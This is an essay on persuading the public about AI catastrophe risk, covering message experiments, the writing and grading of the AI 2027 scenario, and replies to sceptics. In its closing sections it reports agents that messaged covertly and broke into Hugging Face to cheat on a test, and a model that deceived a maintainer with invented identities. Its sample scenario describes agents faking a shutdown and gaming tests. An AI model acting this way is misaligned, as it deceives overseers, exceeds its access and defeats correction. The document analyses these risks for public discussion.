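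Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with anything outside their experience. Research on other subjects supports all three, but they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Roniger's results count somewhat against the first reason, since the frightening article raised both risk ratings and support for a pause. If readers were avoiding the thought of death, that article should have done worse than the hopeful one on both measures.

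Trippenbach and colleagues base their practical proposal on what they call a *spillover*. Outrage over teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots might lead to laws that require independent audits and safety tests before release, impose legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same measures against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause called "the environment".

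The focus groups give the idea some support. In July, participants backed all six policies Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August list included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but would accept particular measures.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the spillover might not happen. Politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public without making governments better able to deal with larger AI risks.

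A more basic problem is that the campaign would leave the claim about catastrophe unargued. If a law requires audits, an auditor looking for chatbots that encourage self-harm won't find out whether a model would copy itself to a rented server. Somebody has to persuade the legislature that auditors should look for this too. That person will have to offer the general argument, a scenario, or evidence such as the Hugging Face attack, and any of these will meet the same two dismissals as before.

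The gap is wider for drastic measures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the world needs a treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Few governments would sign one to protect teenagers from chatbots when an age limit would be easier to adopt. A campaign about present harms can support only the policies those harms justify, which may not include the ones people worried about extinction most want.

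Campaigners who are worried about jobs and children can say so without misleading anyone. But if extinction is their main reason for campaigning and they don't mention it, an opponent will eventually point this out, and people will suspect them of hidden motives, as they already suspect the AI companies.

A campaign can discuss both present and catastrophic harms. The script Engagious recommends starts with present harms and then argues that AI could cause catastrophe, so that people hear that claim and can object to it. Both rounds of testing used this order, so they don't show whether it works better than starting with catastrophe.

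### Persuasion, action and accuracy

Across these studies, warnings tend to raise concern, or ratings of the risk, modestly soon after people read or hear them, typically by a fraction of a point on a short scale. Which serious message people got has usually mattered less than whether they got one at all, though most comparisons were too small or too untidy to rule out useful differences. Policy support doesn't follow belief closely. In the focus groups, it was high among people who weren't worried about catastrophe, and a hopeful article raised it about as much as a frightening one.

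Almost nobody has measured whether people act on these messages. Roniger asked people what they intended to do, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked which message would make them most likely to act, but people often don't do what they say they will. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate change, reports that American parents who read letters from the year 2050 felt more empathy with the people living then. The letters had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to related charities, even when the message came from a member of their own family. AI scenarios may likewise move readers without changing what they support or do, though climate change is a different subject and most of the parents had presumably heard a good deal about it already.

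None of these experiments can show whether a message made anyone's beliefs more accurate. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused. But a misleading talk can also make people more confident. If the true chance of AI catastrophe were 1%, the Harvard audience would have ended up further from the truth, and the survey results would look the same.

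Researchers can't check the estimates against the truth, but they could check some of what good estimates depend on. They could ask people afterwards to state the argument's premises and the best objection to each, to see whether they had understood it or only responded to its mood. They could also let a capable sceptic reply and measure how much of the effect remained a month later, since an honest person shouldn't want to rely on a warning that works only on people who never hear the reply.

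## Writing a concrete scenario

Nobody has yet run a fair test of AI scenarios, so writers have to rely on logic, research about other subjects and the experience of the few people who have tried writing one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered some guesses about why so few have. Any detailed story is almost certainly wrong, so people write vaguer ones or doubt that the exercise is useful. A reader with the right background will find an obvious mistake in anything written in a reasonable time, and other people may use it to undermine the writer's whole view. The work is slow and hard, and it isn't clear what anyone would do with the result. Many of the people most interested in the distant future also expect such a sudden leap to superintelligence that they have little story to tell.

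### How *AI 2027* came about

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025, after more than a year of work. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a shorter scenario that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step in writing, but got many other things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes how he founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel he had promised.

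The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-played a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain builds AI models that speed up AI research, and China steals one of them. By the end of 2027 the models have improved themselves into superintelligence, and OpenBrain's staff have found signs that they are sabotaging safety research. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the *race* ending, OpenBrain continues, people hand more and more of the economy and government to AI, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the *slowdown* ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer development method,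 which works, though the company has only a few months to check that it does.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote a second ending to see what success would require, and because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable. Nobody would have discovered this difficulty from the general argument, although another team might overcome it.

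The research supplements to AI 2027 cover computing power, security, the goals an AI might acquire, when AI would automate programming and how quickly superintelligence would follow. The story was based on only some of this research. The team worked out most of the computing forecast early and used it in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. But they did most of the work on the dates later, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's median date had moved past 2027 before publication, but the team kept the story's dates. Lifland says the supplements on timing mainly explained the team's reasoning.

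### The procedure, step by step

*Stating the general claim first* lets a reader who rejects the virus scenario see how much of the case is left. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, begins this way. It lists its premises: AI could replace human labour in the most valuable kinds of work, this could transform society, the change could be extremely fast, and a fast change would bring dangers that include extinction. It then points out that somebody who rejects this argument might still worry about AI-designed diseases. This order puts the driest part first, and Lifland thinks people find a scenario more compelling to read to the end than an abstract argument, so a sentence or two on the general claim is probably enough.

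Writers should say whether their scenario is a forecast, an example or a proof that a route to catastrophe exists, because critics need to know which they are judging and each can fail in a different way. A forecast fails if events take another course. An example can survive that, as long as something similar could still happen by other means. A proof that a route exists can include improbable steps, but it fails if any step is impossible.

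*AI 2027* is mostly a forecast. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Lifland says the team wanted it to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. They tried to choose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and how far governments would get involved. Then they filled in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals their AI ends up with.

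A forecaster can't avoid this by choosing the likeliest event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any one month it probably won't, so a writer who always follows the odds will produce a story in which it never does. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is

1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup> = 0.67.

The uneventful story would therefore be wrong two times out of three. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have included more surprises, though he knows each one would have given critics more to criticize.

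Critics can complain that a writer who calls a story an example hasn't committed to anything, but they will count the mistakes if the writer calls it a forecast.

A scenario is easier to believe if it starts from human decisions and existing technology. An online writer has proposed a "Mom Test" for extinction scenarios, which a story passes if an ordinary person, such as your mother, would find it believable. In the discussion that followed, one reader argued that a story that sounds implausible until you study it is much worse than one that sounds plausible straight away. Another reader agreed and suggested putting human choices at the start. If a company or an army puts AI in charge of something out of greed, recklessness or fear of being left behind, listeners already understand why.

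The Mom Test measures how easy a story is to believe, and many false stories would pass it. It is most useful for choosing among routes to catastrophe that specialists already consider possible.

Some military writers follow a stricter rule. P. W. Singer and August Cole limited their 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet*, about a future war between the United States and China, to technology that already existed or was in development. Hundreds of endnotes cite the real research behind its weapons, so an officer who finds a scene absurd can check the notes to see which part is real. The notes can't show that the war would go as the novel describes, because the plot could be far-fetched even if all the technology works.

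A scenario about AI can follow this rule for its early steps, since AI agents have already broken into another company's computers and tried to cover their tracks. It can't do so all the way to superintelligence, so the writer should tell readers where the story goes beyond existing technology. *AI 2027* does this when its story reaches the end of 2026. It says that the scenario largely extends existing trends up to that point, and that progress afterwards could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

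Holden Karnofsky goes further and argues from numbers, without assuming superintelligence. Suppose a company builds an AI that is as capable as a skilled person. Training it takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the company can run a great many copies as soon as training ends. If the copies share a goal that conflicts with ours, they can divide up the work of earning money, recruiting people and building more computers, until they rival humanity in numbers and resources. No single copy has to think of anything a person couldn't. A human writer can therefore describe the whole plan, which Nielsen's paradox about superhuman plans rules out when the AI is superintelligent.

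This is a good reply to people who object to godlike machines, but much depends on how many copies there are. 80,000 Hours gives a range from thousands to hundreds of millions. A few thousand would match the staff of one fairly large company, while 300 million would be nearly the population of the United States. The copies would also start on computers that people own and can unplug, so the writer still has to explain why nobody does so in time. The story also depends on the copies wanting to fight us.

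*It helps to mark which steps the conclusion needs.* The race ending of *AI 2027* needs AI systems with goals that nobody intended, people who give them power, and a point after which people can't take it back. The biological weapon is only one way the scenario could end after that point. Lifland says that people had lost by the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing, and that the AI waits because it loses little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without us.

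He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, because keeping people alive would take few resources and the AI might care about them very slightly. So he thinks the most famous event in the story he co-wrote would probably not happen even after an AI takeover.

Marking the steps in a scenario makes the story clumsier and shows critics exactly where to attack it. This is a disadvantage only if the writer wants to persuade readers who haven't noticed the weak point.

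*A scenario should include a second route to catastrophe that shares few steps with the first.* The two endings of *AI 2027* follow the same course until the committee votes, and only one of them is a catastrophe, so they don't provide a second route. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* comes closer. It tells two very different stories after listing seven ways an AI could gain power: hacking, making money, manipulating individuals, influencing society, inventing technology, improving itself and acquiring the means of destruction.

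In one scenario, from Christiano, people set many AI systems to pursue things that can be measured instead of what people really want. A police system told to reduce complaints, for example, might suppress them. At first people notice and correct such faults, and society grows richer. But the systems become too complicated for people to understand and learn to prevent changes to their goals. People may die out or simply lose all influence over their lives.

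The other story, adapted from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is about a single AI that improves itself. It passes every safety test because it has worked out that it needs to be released. Then, "one day, every single person in the world suddenly dies". One reader complained that this skipped the intermediate steps. The writer replied that a very fast takeover would look like that, and that guessing at the technology would only make the story less likely. The second point follows from the conjunction rule, but Steinberg still couldn't learn from the story how AI would kill anyone.

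A critic who rejects sudden leaps in ability can object to the second story on that basis, but not to the first. Both stories depend on AI systems that resist correction. Someone who doubts that premise should hear a scenario that doesn't depend on it, such as people using an obedient AI to cause an epidemic.

80,000 Hours compares us to somebody in 1945 trying to predict how nuclear weapons would endanger humanity. The prediction would almost certainly have been wrong, but the worry would have been justified. The comparison is a little generous, since the bomb had already been shown to work by then. Superintelligence is closer to the article's other example, from 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard first realised that a powerful chain reaction might be possible.

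The second route takes up space. If the experiments on unpacking apply to AI, an example that readers find strange could also make the whole danger seem less likely. The second route should therefore be short and at least as believable as the first.

The writer should date some predictions and name the measure that will settle each one. The most useful predictions are those that sceptics and worried people disagree about and that anyone can check within a year or two. The drawback is that everybody can see the mistakes, as *AI 2027* has shown.

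A scenario should leave out instructions that would help somebody cause harm. The writer can say that an AI obtained a pathogen without saying which one or how. The killing is then the least detailed part of the story, though it is the part Marcus and Steinberg most want explained. To address this, the writer can show a fuller version to a biologist in private and report the verdict, or choose a story that ends in loss of control and doesn't need a weapon. The rest of the story should still be specific, since its details wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

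### Who called it science fiction, and what was wrong with the model

*AI 2027* attracted more attention than its authors expected. Lifland says the response was mostly positive, even from people who disagreed. On the scenario's website, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, recommends it as a way to notice important questions, while adding that nobody can foresee the future. The Star neutrally described it as "a detailed fictional scenario".

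Pinker found the biological weapons and drones unbelievable, but they belong to the ending, the part that the general claim depends on least. Another reader, on a web forum, thought *AI 2027* might be some of the hardest science fiction ever written, meaning that it takes its premise literally and works out what would follow. This reader found old plots in it, such as the king whose trusted adviser is secretly in charge, and thought that the happy ending depends on a convenient device, a superintelligence that people manage to align in time. Looking for such devices is a good way to find a scenario's assumptions, and this one rests on an assumption about how hard alignment is, which people dispute.

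The technical criticism concerned the forecasting model behind the dates. This model used *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Researchers can track how quickly it doubles and estimate when it will be long enough for AI to replace programmers.

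The answer depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. Suppose that the first takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. Then even infinitely many doublings take only

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite on paper in a little over four years, however short it was at the start. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, this takes a little over eight years, and if every doubling takes five months, it never happens. A small change in a number that is hard to measure can therefore move the forecast by years.

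The blogger titotal, who also found the missing premise in Soares's argument, published a long critique of the model. Lifland told AXRP that the critique made some good points, which the team used to adjust the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems with the model earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead listed two "huge weaknesses" in a later model that also relied on time horizons: nobody knows which time horizon would mean that AI can replace programmers, and people disagree strongly about how much the doublings should speed up. The three now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

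Even people who worked on the original forecast disagreed about when superhuman programmers would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the supplement on dates, expected it to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

### How the dates moved

The year in the title was at or near the *mode* of the authors' forecasts, the single most likely year. Their *medians*, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2029.

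Many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction. When the team later published longer timelines, newspapers described the change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for doom. The team had already added a note about the mode and the medians to the website in November 2025. In January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, they replied that they had never been confident that human-level AI would arrive in 2027.

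The forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. They all now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers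 working without AI.

METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worried that some people were overreacting.

### How well the predictions have done

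An early check by an outsider, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that nearly everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The table shows some of those grades and one result from the project's August update.

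| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI assistants for ordinary users appear in 2025 but struggle to become popular | Correct |
| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The best score on a standard programming test reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
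| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Two months at most |
| China starts to merge its AI projects under state control in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

Overall, they judged that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of those were about computing power, so they averaged the categories instead. In August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of that rise may come from their dropping some old predictions, including the programming scores that had fallen short.

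Anyone who tries this would face two of the same difficulties. The authors had shared a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace the graph predicted, but 104% of the pace their model actually implied. They disclosed both figures, but a critic could fairly insist on the 66%, since the public had seen the graph. Their prediction of how prominent AI would become in public opinion was also far off, and they then wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it.

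Kokotajlo checks whether events are roughly following the scenario, estimates how fast they are moving compared with it, and adjusts the remaining dates. This works only if the scenario is right about everything except speed. Almost all the predictions graded so far are about AI's abilities, money, computing power and competition. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy without harming anyone could have predicted the same revenue and test scores. The grades are good evidence that the authors understand the pace of AI progress, but very weak evidence that a superintelligence would take over.

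### Whether the dates were worth it

Because the scenario gave specific dates rather than saying "in the coming decades", some sceptics responded with predictions that could soon be checked. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) was written by a sceptic who thought the scenario was "way off" and looked forward to gloating about it at Christmas 2027, then realised that the gloating wouldn't count without a public prediction. It predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. METR's estimate already casts doubt on the second prediction.

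The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but the entries were less exciting than they had hoped. Lifland would also have liked more good work building on the story, given how many people read it.

The dates, especially the one in the title, were also easy to criticise. Lifland thinks the title was one reason people focused on timing more than the team had expected. Some were annoyed that 2027 wasn't even the authors' median. For months a reader could dismiss the whole argument because its leading author had changed his mind about the year, although a two-year delay would not make a superintelligence safer.

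People who laughed at predictions of rapid AI progress have so far been less accurate than those who made them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Almost everyone, including AI experts, had expected slower progress, and forecasters with excellent records on world politics were among the least accurate. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

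On balance, the dated details seem to have earned the authors credibility, mainly among people who checked them, although the date in the title lost them some credibility among people who read only headlines. A writer can get most of the benefit and avoid that loss by dating particular predictions, giving a date range for the rest and keeping the year out of the title.

### A weak scenario and a better one

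Here is an invented scenario of exactly 80 words, with most of the usual faults.

> In 2031 a superintelligence called ORACLE wakes up in a secret laboratory. Within minutes it has hacked every computer on Earth. It hates its makers because it has learned they plan to switch it off. It designs an unstoppable virus, which swarms of microscopic robots carry to every city. A lone programmer almost reaches the off switch, but ORACLE has seen her coming. By morning everyone is dead. It could happen, because a superintelligence can do anything.

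The following version makes a similar warning.

> If companies build AI systems more capable than people before they know how to give them the right goals, humanity could permanently lose control of its future. This is one example of how that could happen, not a forecast. A power company lets AI agents run its network because its competitors have done so and saved money. Over several years banks, ports and ministries do the same. Auditors sometimes catch agents hiding their mistakes, and developers retrain them until they pass the tests, but some agents have only learned to recognise when they are being tested. Then a regulator orders the power company to switch its agents off. The agents report that they have stopped, and the AI systems that check them confirm it, but they keep running on other companies' computers. By the time officials find out, hardly anyone remembers how to run the network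 without the agents, so the officials postpone the shutdown, which becomes harder each year. The power company is only an illustration, but the story depends on three things: people hand over work that they can't easily take back, the agents want something that their owners don't, and the tests fail to show it. A small group could also use an obedient AI to help start an epidemic, which is a separate danger that requires none of the three. If events are following this story, then by the end of 2028 at least one large power company will let AI agents control part of its network without a person approving each action. Independent testers will also still find that the newest models behave worse when they can't tell they are being tested.

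The new opening gives readers a general claim to argue with even if they dislike the story. The old version made its only general claim at the end, and that claim, "a superintelligence can do anything", could be used to defend any plot. Calling the story an example makes it clear to critics that a flaw in the part about the power company isn't enough to refute the claim, but it also means the story no longer suggests that events will go this way.

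ORACLE became conscious and hated people, so a reader had to believe in machine consciousness and emotion to take the danger seriously. With the agents, the reader only has to believe that training failed to remove a goal. The agents also get their power from managers who want to save money, which is easier to believe than a program that conquers every computer in minutes. Their story is slower and duller, with nobody to root for. It leaves out the lone programmer because she belongs in a film and because the conclusion didn't depend on whether she reached the switch.

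The virus and the microscopic robots are also gone, and nobody dies in the main story. It is still an AI catastrophe because people permanently lose control, but a listener who wants to know how AI would kill everyone won't find out. The epidemic in the second route partly makes up for this. It contains no method, and it gives people who don't believe in disobedient AI a reason to keep reading.

The year 2031 added nothing useful, since a reader could only wait for it. The new predictions are for 2028, and the two sides should disagree about the one on tests. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to repair such faults as they appear, so they should expect the difference in behaviour to shrink, whereas in the story it has to last. The prediction about the power company is less useful because many optimists would agree with it, but if it fails, people are handing over control more slowly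 than they do in the story.

The new version is more than three times as long. A writer limited to 80 words should keep only the general claim and the failed shutdown.

A concrete scenario can still be wrong. A grid engineer might reply that power companies always keep enough trained staff to run the grid by hand, and would notice within minutes if agents that were supposedly off were still sending commands. If so, the writer needs either a business that is harder to run by hand or a better explanation for why the staff are gone.

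## Answering a dismissal

"That's science fiction" and "that's just a theory" can each mean several things, so anyone who answers straight away has to guess which one the speaker means.

### The steps of a reply

One way to answer a dismissal is to ask the critic which part of the account they doubt, since most people can say when asked. The question takes a few seconds and can prevent a long argument about robots when the critic's objection is about lobbying.

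One way to answer a dismissal is to grant the specific points it gets right, since a general "You're right to be sceptical, but" concedes nothing. Nielsen does this repeatedly while defending his scenario, in which a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus. When an imagined sceptic objects that the cult could find the same information in published papers, Nielsen agrees that this was a reasonable reply to early AI systems. When the sceptic says the real worry is scientific ingenuity in destructive hands, not AI as such, Nielsen says this is correct. The objection he considers best is that police, laboratories and other institutions would stop the cult, with AI to help them. He accepts that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but answers that AI may change things too quickly for institutions to adapt. That answer is easier to take seriously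 because he has admitted how well institutions usually do.

The speaker should answer only that objection, even if they have good replies to four others. Each extra reply gives the critic something new to dispute and leaves the original doubt unanswered.

*An answer needs evidence that this critic could accept.* An AI company's report about its own product is poor evidence for someone who thinks the companies exaggerate. A test by a government body would be better.

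Speakers should say what would change their minds, and it should be something that could happen within a year or two. Speakers who can't think of anything are asking the critic to be more open-minded than they are themselves.

### A reply to "that's science fiction"

Suppose somebody hears a warning about an AI that deceives its makers and escapes, and says, "That's *The Terminator*." Here is a bad answer:

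> People said the same about the atomic bomb. A Nobel prizewinner thinks AI could kill us, and so do the people who run the companies making it. You just find it too frightening to think about.

The critic probably already knew that some things in fiction come true. The prizewinner and the company heads would be relevant if the critic had said no serious person was worried. The last sentence is a guess about the critic's feelings and will probably end the conversation. The speaker hasn't defended any step of the story, because they never found out which one the critic doubted.

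A better speaker asks whether the trouble is that the idea comes from a film or that some part of it couldn't happen. The critic replies that software doesn't deceive people unless somebody tells it to. The speaker can answer that:

> I agree that the film isn't evidence, and that most software does only what people tell it to. But in July the British government's AI Security Institute gave a model a hacking exercise, and the model invented several people to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. This shows that an AI will lie to strangers to finish a job. It doesn't show that one could defeat us, because the programmer said no and the testers had turned off some of the safety filters. I'd worry much less about AIs deceiving people if testers found that new models had stopped doing this, even when the models didn't suspect a test.

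The speaker has claimed only what the test supports. The critic can still say such a system could never win, but that is a separate objection that needs its own answer. The speaker should also expect the critic to ask how anyone would know what a model suspects, since testers find this hard to determine.

### A reply to "that's just a theory"

Another critic says that "AI will take control" is just a theory until somebody explains how. A bad answer might go like this, with the critic interrupting before the last sentence to say that the machines are impossible:

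> You can't say how a chess grandmaster will beat you either. An AI would be cleverer than us, so it would find a way. It might build tiny machines that copy themselves and poison everyone at once. All right, but that was only an example, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

The last sentence may be true, since a scenario can be just an example. But the critic asked for a mechanism, and without the tiny machines the speaker doesn't have one.

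The better speaker asks whether the critic wants to know how AI would gain control or how people would die, and the critic wants to know both.

> AI agents could gain control if a company let them run something like a power network to save money, and later found that nobody remembered how to run it without them. If the agents had learned to do something the company didn't want, it might not find out for a long time. OpenAI's agents passed messages they weren't supposed to for about two months before the company understood what was going on. I don't have a convincing account of how everyone would die after that. An epidemic is possible, but I can't tell you how the AI would keep its own power on. I'd still worry, because losing control for good would be bad enough. If power companies regularly switched their agents off and ran the network by hand, I'd drop this story.

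Steinberg could fairly object that the warning was about extinction and that the speaker has retreated to a milder claim. If the conversation began with "AI will kill us all", the speaker should admit the retreat. The speaker also promises to drop only this story, because drills at power companies would do nothing about other routes to catastrophe.

### Ideas that people laughed at

People who answer the science-fiction dismissal often cite nuclear weapons. In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, aircraft drop atomic bombs on cities. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares note that Wells got the details wrong, because his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once, but he had the general idea three decades early.

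In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". The speech annoyed Leo Szilard, who read about it in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He had also read Wells, and later said this was how he knew what a chain reaction might lead to. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to get ahead of Germany. In 1945 Admiral Leahy still expected the bomb to fail, and Nielsen quotes him calling the project "the biggest fool thing we have ever done".

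Rutherford's mistake was reasonable, because the methods physicists had in 1933 used far more energy than they released. Szilard thought of a different method. Roosevelt responded to the warning by setting up a committee on uranium. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine that he had instead first met the idea in Wells's novel and rejected it as fiction.

Wells was right that people could build atomic weapons, but he also predicted, wrongly, that an atomic war would lead to a peaceful world government. A warning about superintelligence needs to be right both about whether people can build it and about what would happen next.

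Asteroid defence is a less dramatic example. In the 1980s and early 1990s, scientists who wanted to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth complained of a "giggle factor". NASA's 1992 plan for a search, Spaceguard, took its name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel, which probably made the problem worse. Then in 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. NASA later set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

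The people who giggled at the idea of searching for dangerous asteroids were wrong, because the search was worth doing. But astronomers have found most of the large asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years, so a danger can deserve a serious search and still turn out to be small. Asteroids had also left craters, and astronomers could calculate their orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

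*Current AI harms are also sci-fi* argues that anyone who rejects future harms because they come from fiction would have had to reject today's harms as well. It cites a 1958 story in which a machine's drawing wins an art competition, some 64 years before an AI image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. It also mentions early stories about computers that predict crimes and about discrimination between robots.

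One reader replied that this misunderstands the critics. The reader said they see no clear sign of extinction, think it would need other things that exist only in fiction, and believe that people who think it is imminent are probably treating fiction as a guide to the future. In this account, the critics aren't arguing that extinction won't happen just because somebody wrote a story about it. The reader added that faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity are nowhere near existing.

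Suppose one in fifty of the ideas people dismiss as science fiction comes true. We couldn't tell from a list of the successes whether AI catastrophe will be one of them. A 2% chance of extinction would be far too high to ignore, but by the same reasoning we should prepare for accidents with teleporters. Precedent therefore shows only that an idea dismissed as science fiction can still come true. Szilard and Einstein had better evidence than Wells's novel, because scientists had split the uranium atom by 1939.

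### What happened at Hugging Face

Since the summer of 2026, people who warn about AI have also been able to point to what AI agents have done. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, seemed to persuade focus groups, while the names of company heads had not. OpenAI gives its own account of the attack in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. A research model that it didn't intend to release caused most of the trouble. The agents were meant to work separately, mostly without internet access. During training in May, some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and later to reach the internet through it. At the start of July, their activity overloaded the service and it broke down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

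The agents soon had a new message board. They divided up the work, broke into Hugging Face and took a limited amount of private data. They then gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alarms went off on 19 July, and the company connected them to the break-in the next day.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most agents already had the answer to their task, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for the official solutions. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the agents had attacked another company, as OpenAI put it, "for no improvement on evaluation score".

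The agents didn't all behave the same way. One looked at the message board, called what others were doing clearly unethical and refused to join in. Another proposed emailing the real owner of a dataset, but a fellow agent vetoed it. A third hesitated to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent told it to. They also got in one another's way, and OpenAI describes the group as far from a perfectly coherent intelligence.

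The incident supports several early steps of the general argument. No human told the agents to attack anyone. Some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group. This is a small, real example of a system seeking power because power helps with other goals.

OpenAI also missed an early warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet, but the people leading the July response didn't understand how much this mattered. They fixed part of the problem and carried on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a different internal model later used what earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access.

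But the agents weren't trying to survive or to rule anyone, and they didn't have to resist a determined effort to stop them. They also lacked many of the protections in the versions OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its usual monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are less reassuring when a company runs millions of agents than when it runs one.

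### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The test mentioned in the reply about *The Terminator* took place in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for 122 runs in total, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

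In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It made up several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some filters, so Mythos 5 hadn't escaped from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI couldn't be sure whether the model thought the people it was deceiving were real.

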